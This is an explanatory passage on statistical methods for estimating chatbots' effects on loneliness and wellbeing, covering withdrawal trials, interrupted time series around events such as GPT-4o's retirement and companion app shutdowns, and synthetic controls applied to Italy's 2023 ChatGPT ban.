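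For bell-shaped scores, each removal shifts the group's average by about a quarter of a standard deviation (SD). If earlier answers explain three quarters of the variation in final loneliness, the remaining spread is half as wide, and the shift is about 0.13 SD. If the final survey showed an effect of −0.10 SD, the true effect could then be anywhere from −0.23 to +0.03 SD, before allowing for chance. The extremes are unlikely, since the extra finishers would all have to be unusually lonely or unusually content, and the main estimate also draws on surveys from earlier in the break. Still, dropout on this scale could hide or create an effect as small as the one the team found.

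### The same experiment on Facebook

The design comes from research on social media. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They offered $150 to a random 27 percent of users to stay off the platform for six weeks, and $25 to the rest to stay off for the first week only. The team included researchers from Meta, which owns both platforms, so it could measure use directly. The study appeared in a journal in 2026.

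Giving up Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD. Giving up Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD, which was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), an earlier Facebook experiment by two of the same economists, found an improvement of 0.09 SD in subjective wellbeing after four weeks. Across seven earlier experiments on giving up social media, including that one, the weighted average improvement was 0.11 SD.

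Comparing the 0.10 SD fall in loneliness with these figures doesn't show that AI assistants are at least as bad as Facebook, because the 2020 election study measured emotions rather than loneliness. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state, but their data don't rule out one as large as Facebook's. Two weeks after the break, their estimate was +0.076 SD, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.07 to +0.22. An improvement of 0.06 SD is well within that interval.

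Dropout was also much less of a threat with samples this large. The long-break groups were again more likely to finish, but only by about two percentage points. The Lee bounds for the Facebook index excluded zero, so the estimate showed some improvement even under the least favourable assumption about the extra finishers. The researchers still couldn't rule out demand effects, and fewer than one percent of the people they invited completed the study.

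### Is stopping the reverse of starting?

Many people will read a withdrawal experiment backwards. If giving up AI makes people less lonely, they will conclude that taking it up made them lonelier. To see when this works, consider three scores for the same person on the same day: one if they still use the chatbot, one if they recently stopped, and one if they never began. Then

Y(using) − Y(never) = [Y(using) − Y(stopped)] + [Y(stopped) − Y(never)]

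The left side is the effect of starting. The first bracket is the effect of stopping with its sign reversed, and the second is whatever past use leaves behind after someone stops. The users in the earlier example score 55 on the WHO-5, would score 56 two weeks after stopping, and would have scored 53 had they never begun. So

55 − 53 = (55 − 56) + (56 − 53) = −1 + 3 = +2

Treating the effect of stopping as the reverse of the effect of starting gives −1, but the true effect of starting is +2. This shortcut works only if the second bracket is zero, meaning that people who stop end up exactly where they would have been if they had never started.

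The sociologists York and Light (2017) call this kind of reversibility directional symmetry. Allison (2018) observes in *Asymmetric Fixed Effects Models for Panel Data* that standard methods for following people over time assume it, usually without the researcher noticing. He gives the example of marriage, where few people would expect a divorce to lower happiness by exactly as much as the wedding raised it.

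A chatbot's effects can last after people stop using it. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical experiment in which long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, are asked to stop using it for a week. They would remain nearly as fluent as before, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, if someone stopped calling a friend in 2024 because ChatGPT answered their questions, the friendship may not recover in fourteen days without ChatGPT. The experiment would then understate the harm of starting to use ChatGPT. It would also miss lasting benefits, such as the jobs in the earlier example.

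The trial shows signs of slow change. The gap between the two groups in daily social interactions widened over the fortnight, so the full effect may not have appeared by the end. Loneliness also fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, though not among those who used it more each day. We would expect this pattern if relying on AI gradually weakens the habit of asking other people. But the researchers didn't randomise how long people had been using ChatGPT, and those who signed up in 2022 may differ from later users in how easily they can call on friends.

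Withdrawal can also cause distress. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that long-term smokers who quit for two weeks tend to become irritable and gain weight, so a short trial could make smoking look good for people. Someone who loses ChatGPT during a busy month may be frustrated for reasons unrelated to how life was before chatbots. Emotional state did not change in the trial, but this frustration could have offset a real improvement.

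A break may have the opposite effect because it is new. Two weeks without AI gives people something to talk about at lunch and a reason to ask a colleague for help. If novelty were the whole explanation, the social gains should have faded as it wore off, but they grew. Two weeks may be too short for it to wear off, though.

The lower loneliness two weeks after the break is hard to interpret. If loneliness depended only on current AI use, it should have returned to its old level once people went back to their old use. The two-week group did report using AI less than the control group, but the logs of people who agreed to share them showed no significant difference. The break may have started habits, such as asking a colleague first, that lasted after people went back to ChatGPT. In that case, the effect of the break isn't simply the reverse of the effect of starting to use a chatbot. People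 may also have kept giving answers that fit what they thought the study was about. The larger figure of 0.16 SD doesn't show that the benefit kept growing, because the 0.10 SD is an average over the whole break, including its early days.

Finally, the effect of stopping depends on what people do instead. Allcott and colleagues tracked phones and found that giving up Facebook cut its use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9 minutes. People who gave up Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps. So those experiments compared one platform mainly with other apps. Blocking 36 AI sites made it harder to switch from ChatGPT to Claude, so the main alternatives were search engines, other people, or doing without. Someone who started using ChatGPT in 2022 may have given up a different mix of activities, including online forums that have since become less active. The colleagues of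 someone taking a break also still use AI, whereas hardly anyone did in 2022.

Evidence on people starting to use a product would help test whether starting and stopping have equal and opposite effects. Facebook reached American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005, and Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD. The 0.060 SD improvement from giving up Facebook is opposite in sign, as symmetry would predict, and fairly close in size. But the early Facebook had no news feed, its users were students, and it reached whole colleges at once.

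Fortune (2026) describes an experiment with 12,365 people, half of whom had personal conversations with a chatbot for 28 days. That half became lonelier relative to those who carried on as normal. This also fits the withdrawal result, but the withdrawal study mostly took away help with work rather than personal conversations.

### Breaks of different lengths

Researchers could distinguish several of these explanations by randomising the length of the break and surveying people throughout. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

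| Explanation | After one week | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's current effect ends | People feel better or worse | The difference remains |
| Withdrawal distress | People feel worse | The distress has faded |
| Novelty of the break | People feel better | The gain has faded |
| Slow recovery of friendships or skills | Little has changed | The gain is still growing |

Several effects could happen at once, and two might cancel out and leave a flat line. Comparing people who have just resumed using the chatbot with people who are still abstaining would show which changes depend on current use. Even a three-month break can't undo a permanent change, such as moving to another city for a job that ChatGPT helped someone get.

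A break that long would cost more than $500 per person at the rate the Stanford team paid, and many people would refuse it. Researchers would also struggle to justify asking someone who relies on a companion app during suicidal crises to give it up. But companies have sometimes taken companions away from such users by changing or closing a product.

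## What does an interrupted time series show when a product changes?

When a company changes or closes a chatbot, it alters many people's exposure on a date they didn't choose. Researchers can study the effects with an interrupted time series. They record an outcome every day or week, extend the earlier trend past the date of the change, and compare it with what actually happened. The extended trend is their estimate of what would have happened if the product had stayed as it was.

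An interrupted time series doesn't require data from before people started using the product, because it compares the same population before and after the product changes. It measures the effect of getting a new version or losing an old one. Like a trial among existing users, it can't show how starting to use the product affected people.

### Extending the old trend

Imagine that a developer uses a program to flag conversations in which the user seems distressed. The flagged rate is 5.0 percent on day 0 and rises by 0.01 percentage points a day. The developer releases a new model on day 60, and on day 70 the rate is 5.9 percent. The old trend would have reached

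5.0 + 0.01 × 70 = 5.7 percent

so the estimated effect is 0.2 points. Comparing day 70 with the average of the first 60 days, 5.3 percent, would give 0.6 points. That is three times as much, because it blames the new model for a rise that was already under way.

Segmented regression makes this comparison using every day in the series. With the change on day 60, the formula that Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021) use in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* becomes

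Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃(t − 60)D + ε

- Y is the flagged rate on day t.
- β₀ is the level on day 0, here 5.0.
- β₁ is the slope before the change, here 0.01 points a day.
- D is 0 before day 60 and 1 from then on.
- β₂ is the level change, or how far the rate jumps on day 60.
- β₃ is the slope change, or how much faster or slower the rate moves each day afterwards.
- ε is the day's departure from the line.

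The effect on any later day is β₂ + β₃(t − 60). The 0.2 points on day 70 could therefore come from quite different patterns:

| Level change | Slope change per day | Effect on day 70 | Effect on day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| +0.1 | +0.01 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| +0.3 | −0.01 | +0.2 | 0 |

The first row shows a lasting problem, the second a growing one, and the third an upset that passes within a month. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, advise researchers to decide which pattern they expect before looking at the results. Otherwise they can try several patterns and keep the one that makes random noise look most like an effect. The paper's example is Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places. Lopez Bernal and colleagues expected hospital admissions for acute heart problems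 to drop immediately, because the short-term effects of smoke wear off quickly, and admissions fell by 11 percent.

The formula in their tutorial multiplies D by t instead of by t − 60. It fits the same lines, but β₂ is then the gap between them on day 0, 60 days before the change. In the second row of the table, β₂ would be 0.1 − 0.01 × 60 = −0.5, which could be misread as a drop of half a point on the day of the change, when the rate actually jumped. *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies* examined drug research and found that 15 of the 60 studies that gave their formula and explained its terms misread the level change in this way.

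### When the projection goes wrong

An upsetting news story or a viral thread can keep the flagged rate high for several days. Each day's departure from the line then resembles the previous day's, which statisticians call autocorrelation. If the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.6, 60 days of data give about as precise an estimate of the average level as 15 independent days would. An ordinary regression treats all 60 days as independent, so it overstates the precision of the estimate.

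Turner and colleagues tested six common methods on simulated data. The estimates were right on average, but the confidence intervals were usually too narrow, even with methods designed to correct for autocorrelation. When the team reanalysed infection rates from a study of hospital cleaning, the p-value for the level change ranged from 0.002 to 0.095 depending on the method. A developer with a long series can check for overly narrow intervals by running the same analysis on a hundred dates when nothing changed. If jumps of 0.2 points turn up on 20 of those dates, a jump that size on the release date isn't much evidence that the release had an effect.

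Seasonal changes can also affect the trend. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in late November 2025, shortly before the Christmas holidays. A researcher with several years of data could estimate how teenagers' moods usually change in December and allow for it. A researcher with only the previous three months of data would find it hard to separate the effect of the ban from that of the holidays without a comparison group.

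People may react to a product change before it happens. Suppose 5 percent of posts in a forum are distressed, and then a company announces that it will close a companion app in 15 days. The share rises to 6 percent that day and stays there, before and after the closure. An analyst who uses the 90 days before the closure as the baseline will fit a rising trend to them and estimate a jump of only about 0.4 points on the closing date. The analyst will also estimate that the effect fades by about 0.01 points a day, although the share stays at 6 percent. If the baseline ended at the announcement instead, the analyst would estimate the full one-point rise.

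A gradual rollout also means that the change has no single date. If a new model reaches another fifth of users each day for five days, only a fifth of any immediate effect will appear on the first day. The analyst can replace D with the share of users who have the model, or line up accounts by the date each one received it.

Companies also tend to change several things at once. When a new model, a new safety filter and press coverage arrive on the same day, the series shows their combined effect. Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest adding a comparison group that the change didn't affect, looking at places that introduced it at different times, or checking whether the effect reverses when the change does.

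Finally, the people behind the numbers may change. Take a forum with 1,000 posts a day, 5 percent of them distressed. After an unpopular update, 500 more posts a day arrive from people who rarely visit, and 8 percent of those are distressed. The overall rate becomes

(50 + 40) / 1,500 = 6 percent

although nobody has become more distressed. The rate could equally fall because the unhappiest users left. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026), a study of the programming site Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, deals with differences between users by giving each group its own level, trend and response. A chatbot study could do the same, or follow only accounts that were active before the change.

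### Thirty disrupted companions

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, applied this design to many product changes at once. The team includes several of the researchers behind the Reddit study of Replika users. They searched for changes that had disrupted people's relationships with AI companions and found 30 on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026:

- 11 withdrew a service, character or model, as when the companion app Soulmate closed.
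- 7 limited how much people could chat or how much of their history they could keep.
- 5 narrowed what people could talk about.
- 4 changed the underlying model.
- 2 removed one way of reaching the companion, such as an iPhone app.
- 1 removed a feature, Replika's erotic role-play.

For 19 of these changes, the researchers could identify a clear starting date and find enough discussion on Reddit. They collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums, covering the 90 days before each change and the 14 days after. They used classifiers to tag signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and a word list to score how intense and positive grief-related language was. They then calculated a daily figure for each outcome.

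They collected the same daily figures from three other forums, one each about films, mental health and the voice assistant Alexa. For each event, they estimated how closely the companion forums moved with these three and used that relationship in the projection. If a tragedy in the news made people more anxious across Reddit, the projected anxiety would rise too, and they wouldn't attribute the increase to the chatbot company. This method could hide part of an effect if people who lost a companion went to the mental health forum for support, but that forum is probably too large for them to change its figures much.

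The researchers analysed the events together in a hierarchical Bayesian model. Each event has its own level, trend, jump and slope change, but the model treats the jumps as related. If a small forum shows an enormous jump based on a few dozen posts, the model pulls its estimate towards those from similar events. When an event has plenty of data, its estimate stays close to what that data alone would give. The results below are for an event with average risk characteristics.

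| Posts and comments expressing | Immediate change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |

Grief language also became more intense, by 0.23 SD, but its interval also included zero. Depression and loneliness showed no clear average jump. Odds are the share of posts with a sign divided by the share without it, so for rare signs a percentage change in the odds is almost the same as the percentage change in the share. If 1 percent of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts, an 11.5 percent rise in the odds would mean about one more such post in every thousand.

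Do and colleagues count the result on suicidal thoughts as a finding even though its interval includes zero. They selected results so that no more than about 5 percent should point in the wrong direction, which is more lenient than requiring each interval to exclude zero. The evidence of an average increase is therefore suggestive, and the true figure could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

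Some disruptions were followed by larger jumps than others. When a change removed or restricted something that sustained the relationship, the odds of suicidal expression rose by a further 46 percent (interval 10 to 91) compared with other changes. When a company offered no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations, the odds of loneliness rose by a further 49 percent (7 to 108). The intervals are wide because the researchers were trying to separate four risk factors with only 19 events, and only eight of the 30 events in the full catalogue came with any practical help.

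### Choosing events because people complained

The most important limitation is that Do and colleagues included a change in their catalogue only if people lost access to the companion completely or there was documented evidence that users had reacted badly. They did this to leave out routine updates that nobody cared about, and they acknowledge that it may overrepresent controversial events.

Suppose companies make 100 changes, of which 80 have no effect and 20 raise the odds of anxious posts by 10 percent. On average, a change then raises the odds by 2 percent. A catalogue of changes that drew complaints would contain only the 20, so its average would be 10 percent. A developer can't use that figure to predict what the next update will do, because most updates aren't in the catalogue.

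A Reddit post saying that an update left its writer anxious can both help qualify the update for the study and count towards the rise in anxiety. This inflates the average, but it probably doesn't explain the difference between more and less disruptive changes. Less disruptive changes generally had to provoke complaints to be included, while complete closures didn't, so the selection should make the two groups look more alike.

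The researchers list other limits. They studied public posts, which aren't a clinical measure of health, and people who post in companion forums may be more attached than other users. Other events could have affected the results, and 14 days is too short to show how people adjusted. They also used one starting date per event, even when the announcement, the change and a later reversal fell on different days.

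The study also doesn't follow the same accounts over time, so part of each jump in the daily figures may come from upset people posting more or from new people arriving. The published formula has no term for autocorrelation, and this omission would tend to make the estimate for any single event look too precise. The averages across events are less vulnerable because the model also estimates how much effects vary between events, and some of the ignored noise should show up as extra variation.

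### GPT-4o was withdrawn twice

Choosing a single date for a product change can be hard, as the history of OpenAI's GPT-4o shows. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, and many users liked its warm style. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes what happened next.

| Date | Event | Difficulty for the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o and launches GPT-5 | People lose one model and get another on the same day |
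| Days later | OpenAI restores GPT-4o | The loss ends for some users within the two-week follow-up |
| 27 September 2025 | OpenAI confirms that it may switch emotional conversations to another model | The company had announced this more than three weeks earlier |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces GPT-4o's retirement | People can grieve before they lose anything |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | The preceding two weeks are no longer a normal baseline |

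If losing GPT-4o in August raised the flagged rate by one point for five days, and its return ended the effect, the average increase over the 14 days from the withdrawal would be only 0.36 points. A 90-day baseline for the September change would include both the August withdrawal and the return. A better model would have a separate term for each event, although some events were too close together to estimate their effects precisely.

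The restoration of GPT-4o also lets an analyst compare paying users with free ones, because OpenAI brought the model back only for those who paid, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. If distress fell among paying users but stayed high among free users who had relied on GPT-4o just as much, that would be good evidence that losing the model had caused it. The arrival of GPT-5 alone couldn't explain the difference, because both groups had access to it. But some free users may have subscribed to get GPT-4o back, so the analyst would have to group people by whether they were paying before 7 August.

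OpenAI could run this comparison because it knows who used GPT-4o and when they lost it. Outside researchers have mostly studied protests on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) calls the August switch a rare natural experiment, but the hashtag arose from the switch, so there is no earlier trend in its use to compare against.

Wu collected 61,846 posts with this hashtag from 6,270 accounts. Posting peaked first in August, then rose even higher around the final retirement in February. By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users were choosing GPT-4o each day, so the protest was largest when far fewer people stood to lose the model than in August. By February it was also an organised campaign with petitions, so the number of posts is a poor measure of how many people were distressed.

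A survey of all ChatGPT users would dilute any effect on the 0.1 percent who used GPT-4o. Even if losing the model lowered their WHO-5 scores by ten points, the average for all users would fall by only 0.01 points. To measure the effect, OpenAI would have needed to survey a sample of GPT-4o users before the January announcement and keep surveying them after February.

### What people posted on r/ChatGPT

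Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, looked at both GPT-4o's arrival and its removal. They studied 137,154 posts in Reddit's r/ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. They used a program to find recurring topics, had a language model label the posts, and tracked each topic's daily share. They then fitted a line whose slope could change only on the dates of twelve major model releases.

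Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7 percent in January 2023 to 3.0 percent in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6 percent to a peak of 3.8 percent in April 2025. For both topics, the slope turned upwards on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI launched GPT-4o. The researchers estimate that a monitoring system using only the data available at the time could have raised an alert about therapy posts by 29 October 2024.

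Dai and colleagues describe their method as a simplified interrupted time series and make no formal causal claim. They are right to be cautious about the date, because their method could place a bend only on a release date, and the next release after GPT-4o was on 30 July. If therapy posts had started rising in early June because of a popular video, the method would probably have placed the bend at GPT-4o's launch. Averaging each topic over 30 days blurs the timing further, and OpenAI had introduced a memory feature only a month before the launch. GPT-4o is still a plausible cause, since several related topics turned upwards that spring and summer.

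We also can't tell from the rise whether users were doing better or worse. About 20 percent of the posts about therapy alone were also personal stories of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8 percent of all posts. More such posts could mean that more people were struggling, that more people were getting help, or that users had become more willing to talk about it.

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, the forum received about 4,900 posts in a week, roughly five times the usual number. At least 30.5 percent of the 1,332 complaints about the change involved emotional use, though OpenAI researchers had classified only 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages as about companionship or social and emotional issues. Emotional use evidently mattered more to people than its share of messages suggests. But a distress rate calculated from that week's posts would partly reflect who had come to complain, as in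 the example with 500 extra posts.

### Why distress isn't a verdict on the product

It is tempting to conclude from such protests that GPT-4o must have been good for people, since they were so upset to lose it. Others see the same distress as proof that it had made them dependent. An interrupted time series supports neither conclusion, as two groups with invented WHO-5 scores show:

| | Helpful chatbot | Harmful chatbot |
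|---|---|---|
| Score had they never used it | 53 | 61 |
| Score while using it | 57 | 57 |
| Score just after losing it | 51 | 51 |
| Effect of having used it | +4 | −4 |
| Effect of losing it | −6 | −6 |

Researchers can observe only the scores before and after the loss, which are identical in the two columns. The columns differ in the first row, which cannot be filled in with data from around the removal date, however much there is. Users' grief after the removal doesn't show that the chatbot was helping them, because people can also grieve for partners who treated them badly.

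Users' posts about GPT-4o don't settle the matter either. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that research on companion apps supports reading the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. That fits many of the posts, but not all. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag, written by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One person had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and lost access without notice.

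Lai also found that people who described having the choice taken away were more likely to appeal to their rights when they protested, so some of the anger was about how OpenAI had acted. People can resent a forced change to a product that neither helped nor harmed them, and they might have accepted the same change if they could have chosen when to switch. The volunteers in Zhao and colleagues' two-week break had agreed to stop using ChatGPT and knew they would get it back, which may be one reason their emotional state didn't worsen.

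It is also ambiguous when users don't get upset after a product is removed. Someone who loses a translation app that had helped them for years may install another one the same afternoon and not be upset at all.

The distress is still a harm in its own right, and a company should consider it when deciding how to retire a model. Do and colleagues' results, though uncertain, are a reason to let people save their conversations or to keep the old model available for a while. But a company might be right to withdraw a harmful companion even if that upsets people for a month, and a lack of protest wouldn't necessarily justify withdrawing a helpful one.

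Following people for longer would tell us more. If the users in the second column recovered from 51 to 61 over six months, that would suggest the chatbot had been keeping their scores down. But a projection becomes less reliable the further it extends. An error of 0.02 points a day in the old slope adds only 0.2 points after ten days and 3.6 points after 180, which is almost as large as the effects in the table. Over six months, researchers therefore need a comparison group that didn't lose the chatbot.

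## Can a synthetic control stand in for people who were not exposed?

A synthetic control is a weighted average of unaffected places or groups that matches the affected one's past. Researchers use it to estimate what would have happened without the event. When a company changes a chatbot everywhere at once, there are few unaffected users to compare with. After a national ban, however, people in other countries still have the product. No single country is likely to match the one with the ban closely, but a weighted average of several might.

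In a study of a ban, "exposed" means exposed to the ban. The comparison countries should be ones where people kept using the chatbot as before, so the study estimates the effect of losing access to it.

### Building a second California

In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010), Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller used the method to study a Californian tobacco programme. In January 1989, the state raised its cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and began spending the extra money on health and anti-smoking campaigns. The rest of the United States was a poor comparison because people there were already buying about 27 percent more cigarettes in 1988, and sales had been falling more slowly.

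The method has four steps:

1. Choose the exposed place and the date of the event.
2. Assemble a donor pool of places that had no similar event. Abadie and colleagues dropped eleven states with their own tobacco programmes or large tax rises, as well as the District of Columbia, which left 38.
3. Find the weights that bring the donors' average as close as possible to the exposed place before the event. No weight can be negative, and they must add up to one.
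4. Keep those weights fixed and compare the two after the event.

If place 1 is the exposed one and the donors are numbered from 2, the estimated effect at time t is

effect = Y₁ₜ − (w₂Y₂ₜ + w₃Y₃ₜ + w₄Y₄ₜ + …)

where Y is the outcome and w is each donor's weight. In the simplest version, the weights minimise the sum of the squared gaps before the event. Abadie and colleagues matched on cigarette sales in three earlier years and on prices, income, age and beer consumption.

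The synthetic California was 33 percent Utah, 23 percent Nevada, 20 percent Montana, 16 percent Colorado and 7 percent Connecticut. Its cigarette sales in 1988 were 91.6 packs per person, close to the real state's 90.1, while the 38 donor states averaged 114.2. By 2000, annual sales in California were about 26 packs per person lower than in the synthetic state.

Now suppose a country with an average life satisfaction of 6.0 out of 10 bans a chatbot. Two countries without a ban average 5.0 and 7.0, so equal weights give a perfect match:

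0.5 × 5.0 + 0.5 × 7.0 = 6.0

A few months later, the donors have reached 5.2 and 7.4. The expected score for the country with the ban is

0.5 × 5.2 + 0.5 × 7.4 = 6.3

If its actual score is 6.1, the estimated effect is 6.1 − 6.3 = −0.2. A simple before-and-after comparison would have suggested that the ban raised life satisfaction by 0.1.

### How much history is enough?

The match in this example is weak evidence, because some mixture of 5.0 and 7.0 must equal 6.0. It would be more convincing if the same weights reproduced ten years of ups and downs. Abadie and colleagues show that, under fairly standard conditions, a mixture can match a long history only if it also roughly matches the exposed place on the unmeasured traits that affect the outcome.

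A synthetic control has an advantage over an ordinary difference-in-differences, which relies on parallel trends. Suppose high energy prices lower life satisfaction most in countries with cold winters. Comparing an exposed country that has cold winters with warmer countries would then be misleading whenever prices rose. A synthetic control that had matched the exposed country through several earlier price rises should respond to the next one in much the same way as that country.

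The ban on negative weights keeps researchers from extrapolating beyond the donors. If the exposed country scored 8.0, no average of donors that scored 5.0 and 7.0 could match it. New Hampshire had this problem in the tobacco data because its cigarette sales were the highest in the pool every year before the programme. Abadie and colleagues advise against using the method when the fit is poor.

*Synthetic Difference in Differences* (2018) combines synthetic control with difference in differences to handle some of these cases. The donors' average can be higher or lower than the exposed place's score, as long as the two move in parallel. If the country at 8.0 had always been two points above the donors' average, and that average rose from 6.0 to 6.3, the country's expected score would be 8.3. The method also gives more weight to earlier periods that resemble the period after the event.

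### Pretending that the ban happened elsewhere

Researchers can judge whether a gap of −0.2 is unusual by using the placebo tests that Abadie and colleagues use. They pretend that each donor had the event, build a synthetic control for it from the other donors, and record the gap that appears afterwards. Since the event didn't happen in those places, the gaps show how large an error the method typically makes. The sampling error of the surveys isn't enough to judge this, because even perfect surveys wouldn't show whether the donors were a good guide to what would have happened without the event.

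With 19 donors, there are 20 gaps, including the real one. If the event had no effect and was equally likely to happen in any of the 20 places, the real gap would have a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. The p-value therefore can't be lower than 0.05, however large the effect. With nine donors, it can't be lower than 0.10. A study of one European Union country with the other 26 as donors could reach 1/27, or 0.037, but a single larger placebo gap would raise that to 0.074.

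If a donor fit poorly before the event, its gap afterward may be large for that reason alone, which makes this test less informative. Abadie and colleagues first kept only the 19 donor states that they could match about as well as California. California had the largest fall of the 20 states, so the p-value was 1/20, or 0.05. They then used all 38 donors but divided each state's average squared gap after the event by its average squared gap before. California's ratio was about 130, the highest of the 39 states, so the p-value was 1/39, or 0.026.

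### A baseline for the group

A synthetic control requires a history of the group's average wellbeing, so it doesn't need individual users' scores from before they first used a chatbot. Different people can answer each survey, as long as each sample represents the same population. Such a history is much easier to find than individual scores, because governments were running wellbeing surveys long before chatbots existed.

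But the surveys have to be frequent, because an annual survey might miss a four-week ban entirely or have only a few hundred interviews during it. Dated health records avoid this problem. Donati, Durante and colleagues (2022) used hospital records to study how broadband internet affected mental health, including urgent and compulsory admissions and episodes of self-harm. They argue that these outcomes point to more illness rather than just greater awareness of it. But such outcomes are rare, and most people who become a little lonelier never appear in hospital records.

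### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that OpenAI was processing Italians' personal data illegally. ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy the next day and returned on 28 April. The ban was sudden and unrelated to how Italians were feeling, so it is close to an ideal natural experiment.

It also came only four months after ChatGPT's release, so hardly anyone could have lost touch with friends or let a skill decline through years of use. The effect of stopping may therefore have been closer to the reverse of the effect of starting than it would be in a withdrawal experiment today.

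Researchers have mostly used the ban to study work. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, records what its users do and when. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) analysed over 8,000 GitHub users. A later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced that analysis with one of over 36,000. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied 88,022. All three estimated the ban's effect on programmers with difference-in-differences.

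| Study | Italy compared with | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria and France | Users who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release software in the first two working days, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France and Spain | No significant change in overall output in the first four working days; less experienced users were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two |
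| Bonabi and colleagues | France and Portugal | Coding activity fell by 6.4% during the ban; reviewing and discussing code was 9.6% above its earlier level after the ban ended |

Bonabi and colleagues also found that programmers took up 8.4 percent fewer new programming languages during the ban, but this result was significant only at the 10 percent level.

The results for beginners conflict. Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper suggests that losing ChatGPT made less experienced programmers more productive, while Bonabi and colleagues found that activity fell by 15.2 percent among the newest quarter of users. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to judge the effects on software projects. The short period can't fully explain the conflict, because their own weekly estimates show coding activity about 8 percent lower in the first week. The teams also defined beginners differently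 and chose different comparison countries. With a synthetic control, they would at least not have chosen the country weights themselves.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, the investment firm Mirova's summary of related work by the same team, reports that shares in Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7 percent.

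None of these studies measured wellbeing. A programmer who writes 6 percent less code may be frustrated, or may have gone home earlier. Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, came closer to measuring how people felt by analysing 15,005 Italian posts on X. But they selected posts about ChatGPT and the ban. Most people who expressed a view disliked the ban, though they may otherwise have been doing well.

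No published study up to December 2026 appears to have used a synthetic control to estimate a chatbot's effect on mental health, in Italy or anywhere else. The study of disrupted chatbot companions by Do and colleagues used a related method, with unaffected Reddit forums as predictors.

### Who actually lost access?

Many Italians looked for a way round the ban, usually a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured this with a generalised form of synthetic control, which estimates the patterns that other countries share and how closely Italy follows each one. They did not use the method in any other part of their work on the ban.

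On 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected, and they averaged 21 points higher over that week. Google measures these points relative to the busiest day, which it sets to 100. The number of people using Tor bridges, a harder-to-block way of browsing anonymously, rose by about 9 percent. The researchers had only about three weeks of earlier data, but searches jumped when we would expect them to.

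Searches don't show how many people got back into ChatGPT, but everyone who did would have made the measured effect of the ban smaller. Bonabi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by repeating their analysis on the first week alone, when they thought few people would be using VPNs. This check is less reassuring given Kreitmeir and Raschky's data, which show that interest in VPNs rose most at the very beginning.

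People could also switch to another chatbot. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible, whereas Bonabi and colleagues say that neither had officially launched in Europe. Either way, Italians were looking for replacements. Bolici and colleagues found "pizzagpt", the name of a substitute, among the searches whose association with ChatGPT was rising fastest. If many people found a replacement, studies of the ban would measure the effect of losing ChatGPT in particular and provide little evidence about going without any chatbot.

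A wellbeing study would also need to account for Easter, which fell on 9 April, during the ban. Donor countries celebrate Easter too, but their holidays and family customs may differ from Italy's, so researchers should check that the synthetic Italy matched the real one over previous Easters.

### When most people don't use the product

National averages include everyone, whether or not they use chatbots. If 10 percent of a population uses a product and losing it shifts each user's wellbeing by 0.1 SD, the average shifts by

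0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01 SD

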